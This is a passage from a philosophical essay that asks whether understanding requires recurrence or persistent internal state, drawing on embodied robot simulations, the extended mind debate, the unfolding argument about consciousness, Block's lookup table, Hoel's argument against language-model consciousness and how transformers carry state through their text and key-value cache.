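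The simulated agent needn't have used this trick. Izquierdo-Torres and Di Paolo explained its behaviour by studying how the controller responded at each instant and how the agent's interaction with its environment developed over time. They concluded that the agent's recent interactions contributed to its behaviour, and that nobody could deduce all the properties of that behaviour from the controller alone.

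In *Reactive agents and perceptual ambiguity*, van Dartel, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and colleagues (2005) describe another simulation that supports this conclusion. They optimised several kinds of controller to categorise objects when identical sensor readings could call for different responses. Agents with an internal memory used it to resolve the ambiguity. Reactive agents, which had no internal memory, also coped by using their environment as an external memory, and could organise their behaviour around stimuli that were no longer present. They did so especially when their movements weren't simply proportional to their sensor readings.

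The body can also carry state in a variable other than its position. A rat's hunger changes over hours, while its whiskers and feet respond in fractions of a second. Montebelli, Lowe and Ziemke gave a simulated robot a similar bodily variable, which was outside its neural network and changed much more slowly than the robot interacted with its environment. The rest of the robot was purely reactive, but the slow variable let it select different actions at different times.

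### What internal state added to Beer's agent

These results don't show that internal state is useless. In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, Beer analyzes in unusual detail what internal state did for one simulated agent. The agent has a round body 30 units wide and can move only left or right while objects fall from above. It has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Its eye has seven rays spread over 30 degrees, and each ray's signal is stronger when the object is closer.

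The signals go to seven sensory neurons, then to five interneurons that are all connected to one another, and then to two motor neurons that push the agent in opposite directions. In simplified form, each neuron follows the equation

τ ds/dt = −s + I,

where s is the neuron's state, I is its total input, and τ is a time constant that determines how sluggish it is. If the input jumps to a new value and stays there, the state covers about 63% of the gap in a time τ. Until it has caught up, the state still reflects earlier input.

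Beer set the connections and time constants with a genetic algorithm, a search procedure that repeatedly varies candidates and keeps the better ones. Agents scored higher the closer they ended up to each circle and the farther they ended up from each diamond. The best agent averaged 99.83% on the 24 trials used to select it and 97.08% on 10,000 trials with random starting positions.

This agent moves under the object and then sweeps back and forth. If the object is a circle, the sweeps get smaller until the agent stops below it. If it is a diamond, the agent pauses at about the second change of direction and then moves away. When Beer switched the object partway through its fall, the agent seemed to commit to catching or avoiding it and then become uncommitted again, sometimes more than once. It settled on a stable choice only when it had almost finished acting on it.

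The sweeps depend on the neurons responding slowly. When the agent passes under the object, its neurons are still responding to where the object was a moment earlier, so it overshoots. Beer calls this "neuronal inertia". If the interneurons have shorter time constants, the inertia can't build up, and the agent becomes much worse at telling circles from diamonds.

A reactive version of this agent couldn't sweep in the same way. The agent's eye, network and body are symmetrical, so when the object is exactly overhead, both halves of the eye receive the same input. A controller that responded instantly would then drive the two motors equally, and the agent would stop. Beer's agent keeps moving because its neurons respond with a delay, so their activity still reflects earlier input.

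An agent may not need the sweeps that Beer's agent used. Mirolli (2012), in *Representations in Dynamical Embodied Agents*, re-examined this kind of agent and found that agents with no internal states could also perform very well on a simple categorisation task. When he made the task more "representationally hungry", the agents' internal states did qualify as representations, in that they stood in for something. Beer's agent evolved a strategy that depends on internal state, but this doesn't show that its task requires internal state.

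Beer also describes the agent and the falling object as a single dynamical system with 16 variables. Fourteen are the states of the neurons, and the other two are the object's horizontal position x and vertical position y relative to the agent. Suppose we replaced the neurons with a feedforward network that responded instantly. For a given object, the equations would reduce to

dx/dt = F(x, y)

dy/dt = −3.

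If the network had no state, the system would still have two variables that carry over from one moment to the next. Its behavior would be more limited, because the agent could move at only one velocity for any given position of the object. Beer's agent, by contrast, can pass under an object in either direction, depending on what has just happened.

### Trails and landmarks

An agent that marks its surroundings can leave a more detailed record than its own position provides. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) formalize this idea in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees a particular other observation came earlier. In their example, a reader folds down the corner of a page when she stops. If she later sees the folded page, she must have seen it unfolded before. They prove that if a history contains an artifact, one can leave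 out at least one earlier observation without losing any information about the next observation.

They also ran simulations in which agents learned by trial and error to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. The agents saw only the squares around them and chose each move based on what they saw at that moment. The simplest agents had between 16 and 576 adjustable weights for each possible move. Without a visible path, agents with fewer than 256 weights couldn't reach the goal. When the shortest path was visible, even an agent with 16 weights did better than one with 64 weights and no path.

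In another experiment, each agent left its own trail, which gradually faded. An agent with 256 weights and a trail performed at least as well as a larger agent without one. The evidence of a similar benefit was weaker for agents with 400 weights.

The measure of memory here is the number of weights, which store what an agent has learned, not a state it carries from one move to the next. The results therefore mainly show that a helpful environment reduces how much an agent has to learn. The fixed paths didn't record anything the agent had done, and some agents benefited from geometric landmarks that didn't show a route. The fading trail is closer to the corridor example, because the agent's earlier movements changed what it saw later.

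Martin and colleagues argue that their trails meet the conditions that some philosophers set for external memory. The trails help the agent make decisions, they can change, and learning determines which of them affect its behaviour. Other philosophers would accept all this and still deny that a trail is part of the agent's memory.

### Where does the system end?

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the best-known case for memory outside the head, Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up its address. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what Inga's memory does for her, so he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked.

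They rely on the parity principle, which holds that if a process counts as cognitive inside the skull, a functionally equivalent process outside it should too (Di Paolo, 2010, *Extended Life*). The corridor robot's position would then deserve the same status as a bit stored in a chip.

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that being coupled to something doesn't make it part of one's mind. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the room warms, but the bending doesn't extend into the air. In the same way, Otto may depend on his notebook even if it isn't part of his mind. They think we need an account of what makes a process cognitive. Part of theirs is that cognitive processes involve representations whose content doesn't depend on convention, as the meaning of the words in a notebook does.

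Critics of Clark and Chalmers are right that causal interaction isn't enough to make something part of a mind, since otherwise the sun would be part of a gardener's mind. But Clark and Chalmers don't rely on interaction alone. In their example, Otto always has his notebook to hand and trusts what it says without checking, much as Inga trusts her memory. Someone who denies that the notebook is part of Otto's mind has to explain why playing the same role as memory isn't enough.

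The parity principle is less useful for the corridor robot. It implies that the robot's position is cognitive if a bit stored in a chip would be, but such a bit isn't obviously cognitive, since a tally counter also stores a number and nobody thinks it has a mind.

Di Paolo similarly objects that under the principle we are supposed to ignore the skull, yet we rely on our sense of what is cognitive inside it to decide what counts outside it. He agrees with the philosopher Michael Wheeler that the principle is useful only together with a theory of cognition that doesn't depend on location.

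Enactivists have such a theory. They hold that processes belong to the same system if they sustain one another. By this test, the robot and the corridor don't form one self-maintaining system, because neither depends on the other to survive. Wheeler argued that the enactive view is incompatible with the extended mind because it confines life, and therefore mind, to the inside of the organism's membrane. Di Paolo agrees that the views are incompatible but rejects this reason. He holds that mind is a relation between an organism and its world, so it is neither inside the head nor outside it.

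The test's result can be less obvious when an animal changes its surroundings. Ants renew a scent trail as they return with food, and the scent fades if they stop. The colony depends on the food its trails help it find. There is therefore more reason to count a trail as part of the colony's self-maintaining organisation than to count a corridor as part of the robot's, although the colony can usually do without any particular trail.

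We can say whether a system has a state without settling these disputes. The robot's controller has no state on its own, but the controller and the robot's position together do, because we need to know the position to predict what the robot will do next. Adams and Aizawa can accept this, since they deny only that whatever carries the state must be part of a mind.

The dispute matters for the claim that understanding partly consists in persistent dynamics, because those dynamics would have to belong to whatever does the understanding. Someone who thinks only the controller could understand can treat the agent's position as an outside aid, like a handrail. The position is harder to dismiss if the whole embodied agent is the candidate for understanding.

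### From part to whole

An ordinary electronic circuit shows that parts with no memory can make up a whole that has one. A NOR gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 0, and otherwise outputs 0. Ignoring the tiny delay while it switches, it is stateless. Now connect two of these gates so that each one's output is an input to the other:

Q = NOR(R, P)

P = NOR(S, Q)

When the outside inputs R and S are both 0, the circuit has two stable states, one with Q at 1 and P at 0, and the other with Q at 0 and P at 1. A brief pulse on S produces the first state, a brief pulse on R produces the second, and the circuit stays in that state after the pulse ends. Engineers call this circuit a latch, and it stores one bit.

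So a system can have persistent dynamics even if one of its components is feedforward. To rule them out, we would also have to know that no other component has a state and that the feedforward component's earlier outputs can't affect its later inputs. In the latch, they do so through a wire, and in the corridor robot, through the robot's position. In a language model, they might do so through the text the model has already produced.

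A critic could reply that the claim was only about the component. That position is consistent, but the critic would still need to explain why the component itself must understand. We accept that a person understands English even though we don't expect one small region of their brain to understand it by itself.

The kind of persistence also matters. The corridor adds only feedback and a carried state, so it does not meet the objection of an enactivist who holds that understanding requires self-maintenance.

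The fact that the larger system has a state also doesn't show that it understands. The robot and its corridor carry one bit, which the robot can use for only one purpose. It can't answer a question about the lamp or work out what to do if someone swaps the doors. Beer's agent has a much richer state, but it distinguishes objects mainly by width, with the boundary at about 33 units. It therefore avoids many circles wider than the ones it evolved to catch. Its ability to sort the objects it evolved with is poor evidence that it has grasped what a circle is.

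Having a body doesn't obviously remove the enactivists' worry about designers either. The corridor robot turns left after a red lamp because its designer wanted it to. *Enactive artificial intelligence* describes the problem that remains, which is how to make features of the world significant to the system itself.

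## Feedforward copies, lookup tables and systems that learn

The robot in the corridor could do without an internal memory because its position recorded the lamp's colour. An engineer can also remove the feedback loop from a recurrent network, without relying on a body or its surroundings, by replacing the loop with a row of copies of the network. If the row does everything the loop did, it is hard to see why understanding should depend on the loop.

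### Unrolling a loop

The odd-or-even device described earlier follows the rule

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ XOR xₜ.

XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. The state s starts at 0, and it is 1 whenever the number of 1s so far is odd. On the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 the device goes through these states:

s₁ = 0 XOR 1 = 1

s₂ = 1 XOR 0 = 1

s₃ = 1 XOR 1 = 0

s₄ = 0 XOR 1 = 1

The last state is correct because the string contains three 1s. The device needs only one XOR unit, which takes its own output as an input at the next step.

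To remove the loop, we build four XOR units and put them in a row. The first receives the starting value 0 and the digit x₁. It passes its output to the second, which also receives x₂, and so on:

s₄ = (((0 XOR x₁) XOR x₂) XOR x₃) XOR x₄.

The row produces the same values in the same order, but activity never returns to an earlier unit. Engineers call this unrolling or unfolding, and it works for any recurrent network that runs for a limited number of steps. The copy repeats the network's units and weights once for every step, so it has to be as deep as the number of steps (*Neural network models and deep learning*, 2019).

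The feedforward copy needs a million units for a string of a million digits, where the original needed one, and a row of four units can't process a fifth digit. The layered network described earlier needs far fewer layers, but only because XOR gives the same answer however we group the digits. Many other rules don't allow that shortcut.

The row is stateless only if all four digits arrive together. If they arrive one at a time, something has to store the earlier ones. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* describes a feedforward copy that does this with chains of units, which pass values along much as the thermometer display passes along its last five readings. A chain of four units stores four steps. The copy matched a recurrent system over at least four steps, for all 9⁴ (6,561) possible input sequences. Like the display, though, it loses older values. An odd-or-even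 device that stored only the last four digits would give the same answer for 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, and would be wrong about one of them.

Some systems without feedback between their parts do not forget in this way. Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, design two circuits for a tollbooth that lifts its barrier after eight quarters. Both use three bits and have the same eight internal states, but influence between the bits runs in both directions in one circuit and in only one direction in the other.

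An ordinary binary counter shows how this is possible. The first bit flips with every coin, the second flips only if the first was 1, and the third flips only if the other two were both 1. No bit affects an earlier one, yet the counter can keep counting coins in eights for as long as it has power. Each bit must keep its own value between coins, and electronic counters usually do this with a small loop inside each bit, like the one in the latch made from two NOR gates. Whether a circuit contains feedback may therefore depend on whether we count its bits or its gates as the parts.

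### Why brains have loops

Some vision scientists have argued that certain difficult tasks require recurrence. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) calls this a myth, since every recurrent network that runs for a finite time has a feedforward equivalent. That equivalent would need to be infinitely deep only if the recurrent network ran forever, which no brain does.

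Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, accept the equivalence but point out that a feedforward network is a special case of a recurrent network, one with no loops, and not the reverse. Many recurrent networks that fit in a skull or a smartphone would be far too big if unrolled.

Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte give several reasons why real systems use recurrence. A recurrent network reuses the same neurons and connections at each step, which saves space and energy and leaves fewer connection strengths for genes to specify or experience to set. It can also finish easy cases quickly and spend longer on hard ones. One image-recognition network they describe does this by stopping once its confidence in an answer reaches a set threshold. By changing the threshold, researchers could make this one network roughly match the accuracy of three different feedforward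 networks for the same average amount of computation.

They also note that some of the best feedforward networks for vision are closely related to recurrent ones. Residual networks, a common type, are formally equivalent to recurrent networks if certain layers share the same weights. Those trained with this restriction did about as well on standard image tests. But a feedforward network can't always be folded into a loop, since a loop saves something only if the same operation is useful many times.

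*Integrated world modeling theory expanded* suggests that unrolling a human brain for even a few hundred milliseconds might take "supra-astronomical resources". This seems too pessimistic for the step-by-step method. If steps of one millisecond are fine enough, unrolling 300 milliseconds would take 300 copies of each of the brain's 86 billion neurons, or about 26 trillion neurons in total. That network would be too large to carry around, but not astronomically large. Unrolling a lifetime of 80 years would take about 2.5 trillion copies of the whole brain.

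The same paper makes the better point that a copy may behave differently from the original once someone interferes with it. If the single XOR unit in the loop breaks, every later answer is unreliable, but if the third unit in the row breaks, the first two stages still work. The paper adds that feedforward copies can't repair themselves, which would matter to an enactivist.

These are good reasons for brains to have evolved recurrence and for engineers to use it. They support the causal claim that nothing of a practical size could do what brains do without recurrence. They don't show that an enormous feedforward copy would fail at anything the original could do in the same time.

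### Two theories that require feedback

The best-known theories that deny something mental to feedforward systems are theories of consciousness. According to the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, the first sweep of activity through the brain's visual areas after light reaches the eye is unconscious, and experience begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. In the experiments that Lamme and his colleagues cite, activity in the first visual area of the cortex rose about a tenth of a second after people were shown a figure they consciously saw. This rise did not occur when another image masked the figure, or under anaesthesia.

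The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi based integrated information theory on features of experience that he takes to be self-evident, such as its unity. He argues that a physical system can have these features only if it has causes and effects within itself that don't reduce to those of its separate parts. Φ (phi) measures how much is lost when we cut the system where the cut makes the least difference. According to the theory, the more Φ a system has, the more conscious it is, provided that no overlapping system has more Φ.

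Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, explain why a feedforward network has a Φ of zero. Nothing in the network causes its input or is affected by its output. In the row of XOR units, the first unit has no cause within the row and the last has no effect within it. The same is true of the first and last members of any smaller group of units in the row. Tononi and Koch accept that a feedforward system could, in principle, copy a person's behaviour over a limited time, and they call such a system a "perfect" zombie.

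*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* allows that a system whose state has stopped changing might still be conscious, because the theory requires only that the parts could affect one another, not that they are constantly active. Tononi and Koch also think that a light sensor connected to a one-bit memory might have a tiny amount of experience, whereas an ordinary computer running a perfect simulation of a brain would have next to none, however active it was. Recurrent processing theory is closer to the idea that a mind is a process, because it requires signals to actually return. Both theories require feedback, which is only one of the five kinds of persistence.

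### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, use unrolling to attack both theories. Their argument has four premises:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, which it ties to what people report about their experience.
2. For any recurrent system there are feedforward systems with the same input-output function, and the reverse is also true.
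3. No experiment can tell apart two systems with the same input-output function, unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Scientists can't assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the basis of consciousness in the brain is what they want to discover.

They conclude that theories like Lamme's and Tononi's are either false or unscientific. These theories claim that consciousness needs feedback, so a theory of this kind is false if it allows that the feedforward copy is conscious. If it denies that the copy is conscious, it is unscientific, because no experiment could support the denial.

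Doerig and colleagues imagine a surgeon who replaces the part of someone's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant. The implant receives and sends the same electrical signals as the original, so the rest of the brain works as before. The patient still says that the rain sounds like music and still tells people "I understand what you are saying". According to the two theories, the operation may have changed or removed the patient's experience of sound, but nothing the patient says or does could reveal it.

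Doerig and colleagues think brains are recurrent because they have to fit inside skulls. Φ might therefore be a useful sign of consciousness in people without being consciousness itself. They think the argument doesn't apply to theories that identify consciousness with a function. According to global workspace theory, for example, we are conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. They sketch a feedforward network that does this by copying the information from each layer to the next, so that other processes can use it at any stage.

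The most thorough reply disputes this last point. In *When philosophical nuance matters*, Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023) distinguish what a system does, the algorithm it uses, and the physical structure that carries out the algorithm. Behaviour determines neither the structure nor the algorithm. Given any procedure that turns x into f(x), we can add 7 to x, subtract 7 again, and then follow the procedure. This is a different algorithm for the same function, and since any number would do instead of 7, there are infinitely many.

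If only behaviour counts as evidence, global workspace theory faces the same problem as Tononi's theory, because a system with a workspace and a lookup table that lists all its responses would behave identically. Usher and colleagues infer that the argument proves too much, since it would rule out most of cognitive science. They quote Herzog, Schurger and Doerig's response that the table also has a workspace if we define "workspace" by its function. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, asks what behaviour would show that a lookup table had a workspace, and nobody seems to have a good answer.

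Usher and colleagues also reject the restriction on evidence. A researcher could test whether feedback matters, without assuming that it does, by using magnetic stimulation to disrupt it in a small area of her own brain and noticing whether her experience changes. This seems right, but as they acknowledge, it mainly bears on human consciousness. If disrupting feedback made colours fade, it would show that human brains need feedback to see colour. It would also give us some reason, though far from proof, to doubt that a feedforward robot sees colour, because the robot would lack something we need to see it.

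In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) answer that a theory like Tononi's undermines the evidence it starts from. Doerig and colleagues had earlier argued that, if the theory were true, someone could build a system that reported seeing a cat while experiencing the smell of ham. Reports would then be unreliable evidence about experience, yet the theory is based on what people say their experience is like. Its supporters can reply that reports are reliable in healthy humans, even if they wouldn't be in a machine designed to mislead us.

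*Time consciousness* raises a different objection, that the argument treats time as a series of separate moments. Real neurons change continuously, so there may be no natural time step to copy. This objection is fair for brains, but it doesn't apply to a recurrent network on a computer, which does run in steps.

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, treat disputes like this one as disagreements about which level of description matters. They distinguish the levels of behaviour, computation, internal causal structure, the organism, and the organism together with its environment. They calculate probabilities from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8 that current language models are capable of consciousness, but offer these figures only to illustrate how much depends on one's assumptions, including the choice of level.

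### What carries over to understanding

The mathematics of unrolling is the same whatever the topic. If understanding a sentence partly consists in recurrent processing, then a feedforward system could give the same answers as a recurrent one to every question about the sentence without understanding it.

The premises about evidence matter less. A report of pain is evidence of the pain, which is separate from the report, and the two sides disagree about what other evidence to admit. Understanding in the working sense is an ability, so if the copy handles every case as well as the original, there seems to be nothing further for the reports to be evidence of. We can therefore conclude that the copy understands as much as the original, within its length limit, without deciding which measurements science allows.

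The charge of being unscientific is also weaker when the claim is about understanding. A claim about what understanding consists of may be a proposal about how to use the word, and experiments don't refute such proposals. But whoever makes the proposal still has to explain what the copy lacks. Someone who denies that the copy is conscious can say it lacks experience, but someone who denies that it understands can give that answer only by assuming that understanding requires experience.

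The evidence for the two theories doesn't carry over to understanding. Lamme's experiments test whether people see a figure, and Tononi starts from features of experience. Tononi and Koch even include detecting the meaning of words among the things people seem able to do unconsciously. A follower of Tononi could therefore hold that a feedforward system understood a letter without experiencing anything as it read.

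It is harder to dismiss the idea that inner processing matters even when behaviour is the same. The idea was originally about intelligence, but it applies at least as well to understanding. It doesn't count against unrolling as such, though, because the row of XOR units carries out the same operations as the loop, on the same values and in the same order. The wiring differs, but the algorithm is almost the same. The layered network is less like the loop, because it works out separately whether the last two digits contain an odd number of 1s, which the loop never does. The row does lack the loop's instruction to "repeat until the digits run out", which is why it stops after four digits, and we could count that instruction as part of the algorithm. But it is hard to believe that someone who follows a four-line argument understands it only because he could have followed a fifth line.

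### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block devised the standard example of a machine that behaves intelligently but has the wrong internal workings for intelligence. Usher and colleagues describe the machine, nicknamed Blockhead, as acting just like a person while looking up each response in a vast table of things that people might say. Block thought that two systems could behave identically in both actual and hypothetical situations, even though one was fully intelligent and the other "not at all intelligent".

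A table like this would be unimaginably big. Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If there are 50,000 possible tokens and a conversation has 100 positions to fill (roughly 75 words of English), the number of possible sequences is

50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰.

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of the sequences are gibberish, but even with only ten sensible continuations at each position, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations.

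Suppose the table exists anyway, and the machine looks up the whole conversation so far each time it replies. The machine is then stateless, and nearly everyone feels that it doesn't understand what it says. Someone who thinks understanding requires persistent dynamics might cite this intuition as support.

We can check by giving the machine a state and changing as little else as possible. Suppose we arrange the entries as a branching tree, with a marker that starts at the trunk and moves along one branch for each token. The marker's position is an extremely detailed state that depends on everything said so far, so the machine no longer has to process the whole conversation. We could also add a circuit that kept the marker moving slightly between questions. Neither change seems to make the machine any more likely to understand.

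The table lacks structure that different cases share. Its entries for "What is 7 × 8?" and "What is 8 × 7?" are unconnected, and a clerk could change one to 54 without affecting the other. If a child believes that 7 × 8 is 54, we expect her to repeat the mistake when she works out 7 × 80 or the area of a room seven metres by eight, because she uses the same belief in each calculation.

The odd-or-even task shows that sharing structure and carrying a state are independent. Here is what four devices would need in order to find the right answer for any string of 100 digits:

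| Device | Carries a state between digits? | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Table of whole strings | No | About 1.3 × 10³⁰ entries |
| Branching tree with a marker | Yes | About 2.5 × 10³⁰ points |
| Unrolled row, given the whole string | No | 100 units |
| Loop | Yes | 1 unit |

The row and the loop are small because they apply one rule to every string. The tree carries a state but doesn't share a rule across strings. A feedforward network doesn't have to be as large as the table, but it can be if it has a separate unit for each possible input.

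Block's machine poses a problem for the working account, which defines understanding as an ability. By stipulation, the machine can answer any question that fits in 100 tokens, including questions nobody has asked before. We could accept that it understands, or we could read the account more closely. To understand something is to be able to use *it* in drawing inferences and dealing with new cases, and the machine uses nothing in its table for more than one conversation. In Hills's charity example, the table would contain the conclusions but not the connection between the claims that leads to them. The closer reading seems better, and it excludes the table without requiring any dynamics.

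The machine's size also makes it a weaker objection in practice. No physical system could store a separate answer for each of 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, so a system that can handle such a range must reuse some of the same structure across them. Its behaviour is therefore evidence about its internal structure. This isn't conclusive evidence of understanding, because the shared structure might be shallow, as it was when BERT relied on words like "not".

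### Do systems that learn escape?

Lookup tables are central to the neuroscientist Erik Hoel's argument that language models aren't conscious. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, December 2025, revised January 2026) starts from how a scientist would test a theory of consciousness. The scientist uses the theory to predict a system's experience from its internal workings, and separately infers its experience from its behaviour, including its reports. If the prediction and the inference disagree badly enough, the theory is false.

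Replacing the system with another that has the same input-output function but different workings leaves the inference unchanged. If the theory's prediction changes, it no longer matches the inference, and Hoel counts the theory as falsified. This generalises the unfolding argument. A theory whose prediction never changes under such replacements avoids this problem, but it only restates the behavioural evidence, so it could never be wrong, and Hoel calls it trivial.

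He extends this to theories about algorithms by using K(f), the shortest program that computes a function f. Every computable function has one, even if nobody knows how to find it. Let N be the program that a system actually runs.

1. N and K(f) have the same inputs and outputs, because both compute f.
2. If a theory makes different predictions for N and K(f), replacing one with the other falsifies it.
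3. If a theory always makes the same prediction for K(f) and every other program that computes f, its prediction depends only on f. The details of N are irrelevant, and the theory is trivial.

Hoel imagines replacing a language model in steps. A very wide feedforward network with a single hidden layer can approximate the model as closely as we like, and a lookup table can replace that network. He thinks no informative theory could count the table as conscious, so any property that supposedly made the model conscious would have to disappear at some step, while the behaviour stayed the same. He concludes that every theory on which the model is conscious is either falsified or trivial. If there is a true and informative theory of consciousness, then, the model isn't conscious.

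Hoel thinks the substitution argument doesn't apply to people because they never stop learning. A lookup table always gives the same output for the same input, so it can't replace a system whose responses change with experience. He also thinks a theory based on learning isn't trivial, because an animal can learn something that doesn't yet show in its behaviour. The theory would then predict a difference that a scientist couldn't infer from behaviour alone.

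O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues had already made a narrower point about learning in *A Caveat Regarding the Unfolding Argument*. They prove that a fixed feedforward network isn't functionally equivalent to a recurrent network with rapid plasticity, whose connection weights change while it is in use. They conclude that the unfolding argument gives scientists no reason to stop investigating whether plasticity is necessary for consciousness, but they don't claim that it is. Hoel notes that many of their proofs assume limited resources, and so don't rule out an infinite static system that contains every possible history.

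Usher and colleagues wrote before Hoel published his theorem, but their complaint about the unfolding argument also applies to the theorem's second step. A theory that treats N and K(f) differently is falsified only if behaviour is the sole evidence of consciousness. Hoel considers the alternative of testing theories only on humans and ignoring the replacements. He objects that this would protect theories artificially, and that anyone who did it could no longer cite a language model's conversation as evidence that it was conscious. The second objection is a good one, but it concerns what we could know about language models and doesn't show that they have no experience.

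The escape through learning is less secure than it looks. Imagine a device that multiplies its input by a weight. The weight starts at 1 and doubles after each use, so the inputs 3, 3, 3 produce 3, 6, 12. A table that looks up only the latest input can't copy this, because it would need three different answers for 3. A table that looks up the whole history can:

(3) → 3

(3, 3) → 6

(3, 3, 3) → 12

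The same method works for any system that learns by a fixed rule from a known starting point, since its output is then a function of all its inputs so far:

yₜ = F(x₁, x₂, …, xₜ).

We could also unroll the device if each stage did the multiplication and passed on the weight. O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues exclude only a fixed network that stands in for the learner without receiving the learner's history.

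Hoel anticipates the table of histories and replies that it isn't a genuine replacement, because it takes a different kind of input. The table receives each number together with a record of the past, where the original received only the number.

This reply protects more than Hoel wants. The row of XOR units also receives the whole string where the loop received one digit at a time. If that disqualifies a copy, then the unfolding argument fails for every recurrent network that takes in a sequence, whether or not the network learns, and it applies only to cases such as recognising a single picture. Hoel's definition of a static system leads to the same result. A system is static, he says, if the same input at different times can't produce different outputs, leaving aside chance and changes that the inputs didn't cause. By this definition the odd-or-even device isn't static, since a 1 makes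 it report "odd" on one occasion and "even" on another. It would escape replacement by a table just as a learning brain does, and all it has is one bit of carried state. (Hoel treats continual learning as necessary for consciousness, not as sufficient, so he needn't say that the device is conscious.)

We can also meet his objection about the input by putting the table of histories in a box with a recorder. The box receives one number at a time, the recorder adds it to the list, and the box looks up the list in the table. The box therefore takes the same inputs as the learner and gives the same outputs. If a theory based on continual learning counts the box as a learner, then adding a recorder to a lookup table gives the table the property that was supposed to set people apart from tables. If the theory doesn't count it as a learner, then replacing the learner with the box changes the theory's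 prediction without changing the behaviour, which is the fault Hoel finds in other theories.

Hoel allows for something like this. He claims to have ruled out only static replacements for learning systems, and suggests that some learning might be impossible to separate into a memory and a process that reads it. If brains learn this way, the box might not be a fair copy of a brain. But the claim that brains store what they learn this way would need its own evidence.

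The charge of triviality has little force against a theory of understanding. An explanation of experience that merely restated people's behaviour would be disappointing, but an account of an ability such as understanding is supposed to tell us what someone with that ability can do. Nobody complains that knowing French is inseparable from how a person would cope with French. A theory of understanding therefore doesn't need to require continual learning to avoid being trivial.

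One of Hoel's examples does bear on understanding. He says that people need continual learning to follow a conversation, because that is how they know what has just been said. If "learning" here means lasting change, the people with profound amnesia described earlier are a counterexample. If it means only that the earlier words still affect how the listener interprets the later ones, it is just carried state, and a system that receives the whole conversation at once has the earlier words in its input.

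## What language models carry from one step to the next

Each time a transformer produces a token, the entire text so far counts as its input, so it comes close to receiving a whole conversation at once. We need to look at how it computes to find out whether anything besides the text lasts from one token to the next.

### One step of a transformer

GPT-2-medium, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because it is small and its design is public. It has 24 layers and produces text as follows:

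1. The first stage turns each token into a list of 1,024 numbers (a vector), which also encodes the token's position in the text.
2. Each layer changes every vector twice. An attention stage adds information from other tokens, and then a small feedforward network adjusts each vector separately.
3. After the final layer, the vector for the last token gives a probability for every token that could come next.
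4. The program running the model draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and goes back to step 1.

This is autoregressive generation. In the attention stage, the layer computes three more vectors for each token, called its query, key and value. To find out how much token i should draw on token j, the layer multiplies i's query by j's key, number by number, and adds up the results. It then turns these scores into weights that sum to 1. Leaving out a scaling factor, the weights are

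wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ),

and token i receives the weighted average of the values, Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ. If there are only two tokens to draw on and their scores are 2 and 0, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, so token i receives mostly the first token's value.

Models that generate text also have a mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Later tokens therefore never change what the model has computed for earlier ones, a property that Klein (2025), in *What Do Language Models Model?*, calls "substring invariance". For example, a model's vectors for "When lions eat humans" are the same whether the text stops there or continues with "they get a bad".

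### The key-value cache

The earlier vectors never change, so the program stores each token's keys and values in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for every new token. For GPT-2-medium, the cache holds 2 × 24 × 1,024 = 49,152 numbers per token. When a new token arrives, the model computes vectors only for that token and compares its queries with the stored keys.

The cache saves a lot of computation, but it contains no information that isn't already in the text and the weights. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, point out that the only random step is drawing a token. With 50,000 possible tokens, each draw adds at most log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, to what the system carries forward. The 49,152 numbers stored for that token then follow from the text and the weights. If someone deletes the cache, the model can process the text again and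 get the same numbers, apart from small rounding differences.

Serving software routinely discards and rebuilds the cache. It typically sets aside memory for the cache when a request arrives and frees it afterwards. Providers may keep the cache in case a later request repeats the same text, but that helps only if the request reaches the same machine. A user who returns to a conversation later may well get a reply from a different machine, which has rebuilt the cache from the transcript.

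### Does state that can be rebuilt persist?

The text so far, together with later inputs, fixes the probabilities of what the system does next, so it is a state in the sense defined earlier. The cache is also a state while it exists, even though the model can rebuild it at any time. The same is true of the value stored in the odd-or-even device, which anyone who kept the string of digits could work out.

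Unlike a language model, which keeps its text, the device normally keeps no record of the digits, so its stored value is all that remains of them. If the cache is deleted, the model can recompute it from the text, which only takes time. Deleting the text as well ends the conversation. So a language model does have a state that persists, and the text is the part that has to persist.

The cache can still affect the model's output independently of the text. If engineers alter the stored numbers without changing the text, the model may produce a different next token. If they then delete the altered cache and rebuild it from the text, the change disappears.

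The answer is different for each of the five kinds of persistence:

1. State carried between steps. The whole system, including the text and any cache, has this. The function that turns a complete text into probabilities is stateless. (Some enactivists claim that a language model has no internal state, which is true at most of this function.)

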